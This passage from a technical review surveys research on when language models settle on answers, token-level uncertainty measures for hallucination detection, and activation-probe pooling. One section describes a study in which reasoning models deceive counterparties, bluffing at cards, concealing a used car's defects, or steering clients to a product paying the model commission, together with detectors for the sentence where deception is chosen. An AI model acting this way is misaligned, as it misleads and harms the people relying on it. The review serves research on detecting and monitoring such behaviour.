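The effect of model size was consistent with the effect of difficulty. On MMLU-Redux, probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer well from the start of the trace. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, they began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Probe results for three versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters were about equal, so the relation with size is not smooth.

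Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty. Their disagreement with Boppana and colleagues may come partly from how they selected traces. They dropped every trace in which the model was correct without reasoning, which removed many of the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning.

### How often the answer changes

A simpler method is to record when the forced answer last changed, without measuring confidence. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* that Qwen3-4B changed its answer during reasoning on only 32 per cent of questions, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The results depend strongly on the task.

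| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 555 |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% | 847 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 148 |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 647 |

In these raw figures, the answer changed in about 37 per cent of cases on average, weighted by the number of questions. The headline figures seem to come from smoothed data, in which a new answer counts only if it persists for several sentences. Smoothing makes sense because forced answers fluctuate. On the numerical problems, the answer changed an average of seven times per trace before smoothing and 1.6 times after. However, smoothing can also discard a genuine change in the last few sentences.

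The average of 760 tokens is less reliable than it looks, because it appears to weight the four tasks equally and to include only traces in which the answer changed. For tool selection, that would be about a dozen traces out of 1,000.

The share of reasoning that came after the last change did not consistently shrink on harder problems. It was only 16 per cent on the 2026 AIME competition (33 per cent after smoothing), but 46 per cent on GPQA-Diamond (60 after smoothing) and 50 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions (67 after smoothing). For Qwen3-4B on the ordinary numerical problems, it was 43 per cent (52 after smoothing).

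Reasoning can be useful even when it leaves the answer unchanged. If checking leads a model to correct one answer in ten, the check is worth making even though the other nine stay the same. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the numerical ones. Also, the last change of answer can be identified only after the reasoning ends, because until then the answer might change again.

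Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, show how much hindsight matters in a simple task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even by filling in a five-line template. The last lines gave the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no". Before each token, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

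δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If "yes" is eight times as likely as "no", δ is ln 8, or about 2.08, and "yes" has 89 per cent of their combined probability. The preference counts as stable from the first token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and the favoured answer does not change between then and the verdict. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict in four versions of the task, and 3.5 to 14 tokens before it in a repetition with stricter formatting.

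The shorter leads may have little to do with hidden decisions. Once the model has written "even", any reader already knows the answer, and only about four tokens remain until "yes". A lead of 3.5 tokens is about what one would expect if the preference became stable at that word.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect the stable point during generation, by stopping once δ had passed 2 in either direction and the same answer had been ahead for three tokens. In the three versions that asked about even sums, the answer at that point matched the final one only 51 to 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Rules tuned to each version matched it 90 to 100 per cent of the time. A stable preference could also be wrong. In a version that compared two sums, the model's preference was stable before the verdict in eight of its ten wrong answers.

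### Commitment to deception

A model can also settle on a course of action, such as misleading someone. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, use resampling to find where this happens, so their evidence concerns influence as well as confidence. Their procedure, counterfactual localization, counts how many of 50 continuations from a given sentence end in deception. They mark a deceptive commitment juncture where the deception rate rises by more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next, and an honest one where it falls by more than 0.3. With 50 continuations per sentence, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 0.1, so few junctures should be sampling noise.

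In each of the five situations built for the study, the model knows something the other party does not and can gain by misleading them. A program assigns the labels from the true state of the game or conversation, so nobody has to judge whether a statement sounds dishonest.

| Situation | The model's private knowledge | Labelled deceptive if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Its own cards | Plays cards that do not match the rank it claims |
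| Guiding someone through a maze, paid per instruction | The shortest routes | Recommends a move that is not on a shortest route |
| Investment advice | Returns, risks and its own commission | Recommends the worst product, which pays it the most |
| Selling a used car | The car's defects | Conceals or plays down a defect |
| Negotiating a job offer | Its other offers | Falsely claims to have a higher one |

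The instructions never tell the model to deceive, but in some cases they offer deception as an option. The car seller must choose between an action named for disclosing the defect and one named for concealing it, and bluffing is a normal part of the card game. The labels also record actions, not intentions, and Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that a poor move in the maze may be a mistake. The data are therefore better suited to studying when a model settles on a deceptive option than to estimating how often models would deceive people unprompted.

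The resulting collection contains 100,000 traces from four reasoning models, half of them deceptive, with deception rates for about 1.46 million sentences. Merrill and Srivastava kept pairs of traces from the same starting point, one honest and one deceptive, so the collection covers only situations where the model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. To save computation, they searched for the largest changes in deception rate instead of testing every sentence. The table shows how many traces contain a juncture toward their eventual outcome.

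| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Honest traces with an honest juncture |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

Most deceptive traces from three of the four models have no such juncture. In some traces, the model may already have been likely to deceive when it began to reason. If the deception rate starts at 0.8, no sentence can raise it by more than 0.2, whereas in an honest trace it has to fall from 0.8 to zero. This would explain why GPT-OSS-20B has few deceptive junctures and many honest ones. In other traces, the rate may rise gradually. An auditor who looks for one decisive sentence in a deceptive trace will therefore often find none. Where deceptive junctures occur, the first comes on average 57 to 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning.

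### Recognizing the decisive sentence

Merrill and Srivastava tested whether people could recognize the junctures, using 100 examples from traces that ended in deception, with five paid annotators for each example. When annotators read an excerpt that stopped just before the juncture, the majority predicted deception for 26 per cent of the examples and found the outcome unclear for the other 74 per cent. When the excerpt included the juncture, the majority predicted deception for 79 per cent.

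In a second task, annotators marked the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. In about a third of responses, they reported no clear decision yet. Where a majority chose a sentence, it matched the detected one in 97 per cent of examples. Individual annotators matched it less often, 63 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Simple word cues did much worse. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to detect deceptive junctures in four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers based on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of at most 0.544, barely better than guessing. A card bluff and a car sale share little vocabulary, so words learned in one situation are of little use in another.

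Attention features transferred better, with AUROCs of 0.641 to 0.729. They describe how much the model draws on the current sentence compared with earlier text, and how abruptly this changes from one sentence to the next. The changes were more informative than the absolute levels. Hidden states gave similar results, from 0.645 to 0.714, and combining them with the attention features raised the best result to 0.755. But a trace has dozens of sentences and few junctures, so at these AUROCs most sentences a detector flagged would probably be false alarms.

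Human readers often found the decision in the text, so the weak word cues show only that a list of suspicious words will not work in a new situation. A language model that reads for meaning would be a fairer baseline for the attention features than a word count.

### Reading the later part of a trace

An auditor who wants to know how a model reached its answer should be wary of what the model writes after settling on it. A sentence such as "Wait, let me check this" may introduce a real check, but it is weak evidence that the answer was still undecided. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realizations and changes of direction were about half as frequent in traces where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045). Within a trace, however, these moments did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence. Frequent reconsiderations therefore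 suggest that the probe was not confident throughout the trace, but a single "wait" does not show where the model changed its mind.

The later text can still contain information that a forced answer does not reveal. A model that has settled on concealing a car's defect still has to decide what to tell the buyer, and its reasoning may show whether it recognized the defect as dangerous. A model that has settled on an answer to a science question may later notice that one of its assumptions was doubtful and leave this out of its reply. Scalena and colleagues also caution that reasoning after the boundary may affect later turns of a conversation, an effect their experiments did not test.

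They also did not study models that use tools or carry out long tasks, and they note that such work may have no single boundary. A model tidying someone's files makes many decisions in one trace. It may settle early on which folder to clean up and only much later on whether to archive or delete the contents. An auditor who stopped reading at the first settled decision would then miss the more dangerous one.

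## Estimating uncertainty from the model's probabilities at selected tokens

Entropy and surprisal can be calculated from probabilities the model has already computed, whereas forced answers and resampling require running the model again. Researchers use entropy and surprisal to look for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the model's source material does not support. These measures capture uncertainty, not how much computation a token needs or how much influence it has. Using them to flag a questionable answer also requires deciding which tokens to measure.

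### How averaging can hide an uncertain token

The simplest estimate is the average entropy over all tokens. Suppose a model names Australia's capital in a sentence of 20 tokens, and only one token selects the city. The entropy at that token is 1.2 nats when the probability is spread over several cities and 0.1 when nearly all of it is on one, while the other 19 tokens average 0.2. The mean for the sentence is then 0.25 nats in the first case and 0.195 in the second, so averaging reduces a difference of 1.1 nats to 0.055.

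The smaller difference does not lower AUROC by itself, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank. But variation in the other tokens can change the ranking. If the sure model writes a sentence that could be worded in many ways, and the other 19 tokens average 0.3 nats, the mean rises to 0.29 and the sure answer looks less certain than the unsure one. Averaging is therefore most harmful in long answers where the wording varies a lot and only a few tokens state the facts.

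*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of this dilution, using a detector trained to estimate the probability that each token is wrong. The researchers generated ten new solutions to each MATH-500 problem that GPT-4o-mini had first answered incorrectly, and selected the one the detector rated best. Selecting by the average over all tokens gave a correct answer 31.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for the average over the worst-rated tenth. However, selecting by the single best-rated token worked better still, which dilution by easy tokens would not predict.

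### Semantic entropy

Another approach ignores individual tokens and compares whole answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, which a second model checks. Semantic entropy, in its simplest form, is the entropy of the groups:

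SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If six of ten answers are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten are Canberra, it is zero, even if their wording differs. This method amounts to resampling from the start of the answer, so it shows how uncertain the outcome was, but not which token determined it.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats each wording as a different answer. The method can still treat a difference in detail as a difference in meaning. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method put the two answers in separate groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

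Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Farquhar and colleagues did not design the method for consistent errors, such as a misconception the model learned from its training data.

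Semantic entropy takes much more computation than entropy at a token, and long texts need additional steps. To check biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each one into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This can flag doubtful claims, but it requires many more generations than writing the biography.

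### One token against ten sampled answers

Much of the information in those samples may already be available at the first token of the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, let the model answer once, always taking its most probable token. They skip any spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", and define first-token confidence as

φ = 1 − H / ln K

where H is the entropy over the K most probable tokens at that position, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. They set K to 100, so ln K is 4.61. If two tokens have a probability of one half each, H is 0.69 and φ is 0.85. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, φ falls to 0.72.

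They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of short factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. For comparison, they sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many agreed in meaning with the original. This measure is similar to semantic entropy but not the same. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct.

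| Measure | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Confidence the model reports in words | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, and agreement in meaning had 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. Part of the difference may come from the coarseness of the agreement score. With ten samples, the score can take only eleven values, so many answers tie, and the AUROC counts each tied pair as half a success. The two measures were fairly strongly correlated (0.67 on average), and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone.

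This is good evidence that one token can replace ten samples for short factual answers. It does not show that the first token is better than the whole answer, because the experiment included no average over the answer's tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison for Qwen3.5-9B on 3,000 short-answer questions. The first token's log-probability had an AUROC of 0.812, and the mean over the whole answer had 0.806. With answers of one to three tokens, averaging does little to dilute the first token's signal.

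The first token may also come before the point where possible answers differ. The two answers about sotorasib differ only in their last letter, so a model could assign high probability to the first token but split its probability at the token containing that letter. Gabriel and Wang restrict their claims to short answers in English and do not expect the measure to catch falsehoods that the model states with high confidence.

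### The beginning of a false statement

In longer texts, a false statement can begin anywhere. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examines where in such a statement the model is uncertain. Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from source material, in which human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicted or did not support. They recomputed the token probabilities for four models, three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral. Each model's texts contained between 1,395 and 1,953 marked passages.

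At the first token of a marked passage, entropy separated hallucinated tokens from others with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. At later tokens, the AUROC was barely above 0.5. The first token probably narrows the choice of later ones. After "Ramos" in an invented birthplace, for example, "Mejia" is easy to predict. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in names, but they measured computation, so the two patterns may have different causes.

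The result depends on annotators having already found where each false passage begins. It also varied widely between responses, so a detector that worked well on one text could fail on another. The models are old, and Snel and Oh present their work as an analysis, not as a usable detector.

This result also calls for caution because it comes from comparing the first tokens of false passages with all the other tokens in the texts, including punctuation, word endings and many function words. False passages often begin with a name or a number, where entropy may be high even when the statement is true. A fairer test would compare the first tokens of false names with those of true ones.

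*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) has the same weakness. In models that reason about images, entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the first hallucinated token and then dropped sharply at the next. The average change in correct texts was 0.012, but the researchers measured it at random positions, most of which would not begin a factual claim.

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built HalluEntity from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the texts into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place, and labelled each unit as hallucinated or not. They then scored each unit by averaging the entropy or surprisal of its tokens. Both scores had an AUROC of only 0.57. Flagging units by entropy at the best threshold caught 86 per cent of the hallucinated units, but only 17 per cent of the flagged units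 were hallucinated, compared with 15 per cent of all units.

The best of the five scores, called Focus, reached 0.78. It counts only keywords, adjusts for word rarity, and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones that attend to them. Some of the improvement is easy to get, because the dataset labels neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, and any score that leaves out function words gets those right automatically. Focus still wrongly flagged many true names.

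Uncertainty and errors also tended to occur in different parts of a sentence. Hallucination rates rose from 9 per cent in the first six words to 36 per cent in the last six, while surprisal missed more hallucinations towards the end. Yeh and colleagues measured uncertainty by how predictable ChatGPT's biographies were to 17 other models, so ChatGPT itself may have been unsure at places where those models were not.

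Passing evidence forward makes sense because hallucinated words come in runs. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports that a word in RAGTruth has a 90 per cent chance of being hallucinated if the previous word was, and a 0.6 per cent chance if it was not. A detector that read the words in sequence reached an AUROC of 0.840. Among detectors that judged each word separately, a network of about the same size reached 0.765 and a simple weighted sum reached 0.730. Besides uncertainty, the detectors' 33 features described overlap with the source and whether a separate model found contradictions.

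The same features gave much weaker results when the detector had to raise an alarm as the text appeared. In Itkin (2026), *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, every detector caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations when its threshold allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens. That rate is high, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens and a text with no errors would therefore set off more than one alarm on average. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the hallucinations they caught, which is longer than the median hallucinated passage of five words.

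### When the right answer has probability but loses

Yeom and colleagues examine the probabilities at the commitment step, the output token at which the model begins to state its answer. For short answers from models trained to follow instructions, they take this to be the first token. Entropy at this step can be high because the model is undecided between different answers, or because it is undecided between spellings of the same one. To separate the two, they add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the correct answer:

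P(correct) = Σ p(v), for every v that begins an accepted form of the answer

In the main example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Its possible first tokens include "Saint", with a probability of 0.244, "C", with 0.131, and "St", with 0.115, and the correct answer receives about 0.50 in all. But the most probable single token is "Mos", with 0.312, which begins a different answer. A model that always picks its most probable token therefore writes "Mos", even though the correct answer has a higher total probability.

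The researchers call an error a commitment failure if the correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 at this step. They tested nine instruction-tuned models on 3,000 questions each. Between 16 and 47 per cent of the errors met this condition, and the share rose with model size in both families. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Errors | Commitment failures | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
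|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |

The last column matters most for interpreting the result. In about 80 per cent of commitment failures, the first token could begin the correct answer, and the error came later. For example, the model answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" counts towards the correct answer, but the model may have been producing "Adam Levine" from the start. Titles such as "Sir" cause the same problem because they begin many names.

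These cases cannot establish the claim in the work's subtitle that larger models misfire "despite knowing the answer". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish belief in the correct answer from a wrong answer that begins the same way. The cases with a wrong first token are better evidence, but they make up only 3 to 10 per cent of all errors. The automatic grading may also inflate the larger figure. It compares each response with a list of accepted forms, so it could mark a correct answer in an unlisted form as an error, and such an answer would often have a correct first token.

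The second token of a wrong answer can also look right. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77 and 83 per cent of the answers that went wrong after a correct first token also had a second token that fitted an accepted answer. The average entropy at that second token was only 0.05 and 0.10 nats, which indicates near certainty. A reader would have to check beyond the second token to find the mistake in these answers.

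The Saint Basil's example is also not typical of large models. When the first token was wrong in Qwen2.5-72B, a single spelling usually held almost all of the correct answer's probability, and the wrong token was more probable. Grouping the top tokens by answer and choosing the group with the highest total probability corrected only 1.8 per cent of such errors in that model and 2.4 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the versions without instruction tuning, it corrected 6.7 and 5.7 per cent.

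Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct answer much less probability when it failed than when it answered correctly, with averages of about 0.26 and 0.79 reported in an appendix. This accounts for most of the difference between the two groups. The main text says instead that both groups had the same amount of probability on the correct answer and that failures merely spread it over more spellings, but the groups were matched only in having at least 0.2 on the correct answer.

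Larger instruction-tuned models are more confident when they get the first token wrong, which leaves less entropy to serve as a warning sign. The average probability of a wrong first token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models. In models without instruction tuning, it stayed around 0.3 at every size.

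The summed probability can be computed only when the correct answer is known, so it can help explain errors but cannot detect them in use. Its AUROC of 0.887 for Qwen3.5-9B is therefore not comparable with the 0.812 for ordinary first-token probability. Averaging the summed probability over the whole answer lowered its AUROC to 0.738, but this drop is weak evidence of dilution. The sum counts only tokens that can begin the correct answer, so it is nearly zero at every later position, and its average mostly reflects the answer's length.

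It is also unclear whether the main result holds for longer answers. The main text reports that when Qwen3.5-9B answered incorrectly in full sentences, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.77 at the commitment step. An appendix describes the same probability as close to zero throughout. The appendix includes only responses with one clear answer, which may explain part of the conflict, but the paper does not resolve it.

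### Opening stretches of long reasoning

In a long reasoning trace, it is not obvious which token begins the answer, so Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, compare opening stretches of the trace with the whole. They compute five measures of uncertainty at each token, including entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities. They then take the mean and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and train a classifier to predict from these ten numbers whether the final answer will be wrong.

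The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged traces that fail, and recall is the share of failing traces that the classifier flags. Guessing gives a score equal to the failure rate, which varies by task, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

The most informative prefix is the opening stretch of tokens with the highest score. For Gemma4-31B on programming problems, it was the first 256 tokens, which scored 0.430, compared with 0.374 for the whole trace. For GPT-4o on MATH-500, the first 128 tokens scored 0.376 and the whole trace scored 0.545. Thoria and colleagues call the first pattern "committed failure" because they think the model has settled on a wrong approach and later tokens only add noise. They call the second pattern "persistent uncertainty".

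They call the end of the most informative prefix the commitment point. It marks where failure is easiest to predict from uncertainty, but the experiment did not test whether the model had settled on an answer by then. This differs from the commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues found with forced answers. The position is also approximate, because there were only six prefix lengths to choose from.

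The predictions held in 20 of 23 cases, each a model paired with a benchmark or with problems of one difficulty level. This test is not independent of how the researchers sorted the cases. They labelled a case committed if some opening stretch scored higher than the whole trace with enough statistical support, and persistent otherwise. The definition therefore guaranteed that all 14 committed cases would have an opening stretch that scored higher, as predicted. Only the nine persistent cases could have contradicted the prediction, and three did, though by small margins. Coin tosses would get six or more of the nine right about a quarter of the time.

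Choosing the best of six lengths also favours the opening stretches. If the six differences from the whole trace were independent noise, at least one would be positive 98 per cent of the time. The stretches overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above half. The average advantage in the committed cases was only 0.013, and even that is probably too high, because the researchers chose the opening stretch and measured its advantage on the same data. They could have avoided both problems by using half of the questions to sort the cases and choose the stretch, and the other half to test the prediction.

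Token probabilities from the opening of a trace sometimes predict failure about as well as those from the whole trace, and in a few cases they may do clearly better. For two model and benchmark pairs (Gemma4-31B on programming and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500), the confidence interval for the advantage excluded zero, although the interval did not account for the choice among six opening lengths. Nobody could predict which pattern a new model would follow, since GPT-4o showed one pattern on MATH-500 and a weak form of the other on GPQA Diamond.

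On GPQA Diamond, agreement among 15 sampled answers worked much better than uncertainty from a single trace, scoring about 0.78 in three models compared with about 0.42. Adding single-trace uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, with confidence intervals that included zero. On short factual questions, by contrast, uncertainty at one token worked as well as sampling ten answers. A short answer often reveals the model's choice in its first token, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its possible answers diverge.

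Single-trace uncertainty could still save computation by identifying questions that don't need more samples. With Gemma4-31B, the researchers could skip the extra answers for the 30 per cent of questions with the most confident traces, because none of the 20 questions on which the majority answer was wrong fell in that group. With so few failures, the share that can safely be skipped might be quite different on another set of questions.

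### Confident errors

All these measures rely on the model being less certain when it is wrong. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested how often that fails, using seven benchmarks and four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The share of wrongly answered questions for which all sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39 per cent on a set of ambiguous questions to 99 per cent on summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero in every such case. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.51 on four of the seven benchmarks, about the same as guessing.

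Some of these errors were less consistent than they seem. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers using a similarity score with a fixed cut-off, so two summaries that differed in one figure could easily end up in the same group. On the financial summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, while a measure that used the similarity scores directly reached 0.750. This suggests that the wrong summaries did tend to vary, but too little to be placed in separate groups.

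Token probabilities caught some of the errors that semantic entropy missed. The researchers combined the average entropy of the tokens with the variation in confidence between the sampled answers. Among wrong answers in a single meaning group, 21 to 56 per cent, depending on the benchmark, still had lower uncertainty than the median correct answer. A measure with no information would give 50 per cent, so the combined measure helped considerably on some benchmarks and not at all on at least one. Taking the lowest figure from each range, both methods missed at least 8 per cent of wrong answers on every benchmark.

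Because this measure averages over whole answers, it may have diluted some of the uncertainty, which a better choice of tokens might recover. This is most likely to work when the model is undecided between answers with different meanings, the answer begins at a recognizable place, and the rest of the text varies for unrelated reasons. An example is a 20-token sentence in which one token names a city.

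The model may write every part of a learned misconception with high probability, so no single token would show uncertainty. Sampling ten answers will mostly produce the same mistake. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as a reliable source to compare the answer with, or possibly a probe on the hidden states at the answer tokens.

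## Which tokens activation probes should read

A probe reads a model's hidden states, so it can sometimes detect errors in the model's high-confidence output. But a text of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states at every layer, and the probe's builder must decide which to use and how to combine them. This choice, called pooling, can determine whether a probe catches almost every attack or misses almost all of them.

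A probe detects the property in its training labels, such as falsehood or harmful intent. This property is different from how much computation a token needs, how uncertain the model is about it, or how much it influences the outcome. Some researchers choose tokens by something close to influence, but most choose them by position or let the probe learn which to use.

### Five pooling rules

A linear probe gives each token a score, zₜ = w · hₜ + b, where hₜ is the token's hidden state and training sets w and b. For a text of n tokens, the common pooling rules are:

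| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | zₙ |
| Mean | (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n |
| Maximum | the largest zₜ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of k successive scores |
| Learned attention | Σ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σ exp(q · hₛ) |

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) give the attention rule in this form in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Both q and v are learned during training, where q determines how much weight a token gets and v determines what the token contributes. The weights aₜ sum to 1.

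For a linear probe, averaging the hidden states and then scoring the result is the same as averaging the scores, but this is not true of the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum of each dimension of the hidden state separately across tokens, which can combine values from many tokens into a state that never occurred.

### A strong signal on one token, or a weak one on every token

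Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and each token's score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one kind of faulty text, a single token in the middle has an extra signal of 5. In another, every token has an extra signal of 0.3.

Averaging 200 scores reduces the noise to 1/√200, or about 0.07. The single strong signal adds only 5/200, or 0.025, to the mean, which is about a third of the noise. The weak signal adds 0.3, more than four times the noise.

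The maximum behaves the other way round. Noise alone produces a maximum of about 2.75 in 200 tokens, and a token with a score near 5 stands out clearly. The weak signal raises the typical maximum only to 3.05, and the maximum varies by more than that from one text to the next. These are the resulting AUROCs for telling faulty texts from texts with noise only:

| Rule | 5 on one token | 0.3 on every token |
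|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.60 | above 0.99 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.71 |

A rolling mean works well when the signal covers a short passage. If ten successive tokens each have an extra signal of 2, the mean over a ten-token window covering them is about 2. Noise alone raises a ten-token mean above 1.2 in fewer than 2 per cent of texts.

The example treats the tokens as independent, but each hidden state depends on the tokens before it. A model may therefore carry a signal from the middle of a text to its end, in which case the last token could be the best one to read.

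### Exact answer tokens

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of probing the tokens that state the answer. Earlier probes for errors usually read the last token of the response or of the question. If the response is "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", neither token is part of "Hartford", the word that makes the sentence true or false.

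Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever the model writes afterwards. This definition is close to influence, but it concerns the answer as written and does not involve resampling. It also doesn't measure uncertainty or computation. In practice, they gave a second language model a few examples and had it pick out the answer, rather than applying the definition token by token.

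They trained linear probes at different positions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on trivia questions, a test of gender stereotypes in interpreting pronouns (Winobias), and mathematics.

| Model and task | End of question | Last token written | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
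| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The gain over the last token written ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. Measures based on output probabilities also often improved when Orgad and colleagues restricted them to the answer, though not on Winobias.

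Probes worked better on the last token of the answer than on the first. This is compatible with the finding that uncertainty is most informative at the first token, because entropy describes the choice before the model makes it, whereas the hidden state at the last answer token is the first one to draw on the complete answer. If the model wrongly answers "Adam Levine", a probe that reads only "Adam" uses a hidden state computed before the mistake appears.

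The probe signal was also fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. It weakened as the response began and peaked at the answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that in models above about 1 billion parameters, detection worked best before the first output token. But the difference from a position four tokens later was statistically significant in only two models, and output confidence outperformed the probes in all six models above 410 million parameters. A reading taken before the response begins can give early warning that a question is too hard, but it can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one sampled for the same question, because the hidden state at that point is identical for both.

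Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between tasks that required different skills. A probe trained on factual recall may therefore work poorly on sentiment analysis, even if it reads the right token.

### Invented names in long texts

A long response contains many claims, so it has no single exact answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead labels individual entities, such as names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, marked each entity and looked for evidence that it was genuine. Every token in an unsupported entity got the label "hallucinated".

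A human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of these labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 81 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

The labels also cover more tokens than the mistake itself. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two kinds of training loss:

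loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of token losses) + ω × (sum of span losses)

The token loss penalises every token whose score disagrees with its label, while the span loss depends only on the highest score within each entity. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting weight from the token loss to the span loss. The probe therefore learns from all tokens at first, then increasingly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

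Suppose "born in 2002" is hallucinated, and the probe assigns its four tokens hallucination probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token loss sums −ln p over all four tokens to give 6.3, nearly all of it from the three harmless tokens. The span loss uses only the highest probability, so it is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. For a genuine entity, the span loss is low only if every token has a low score.

The table compares linear probes with uncertainty measures on two models. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual text, HealthBench contains medical questions, and TriviaQA contains questions with short answers.

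| Test and model | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| LongFact, Llama 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
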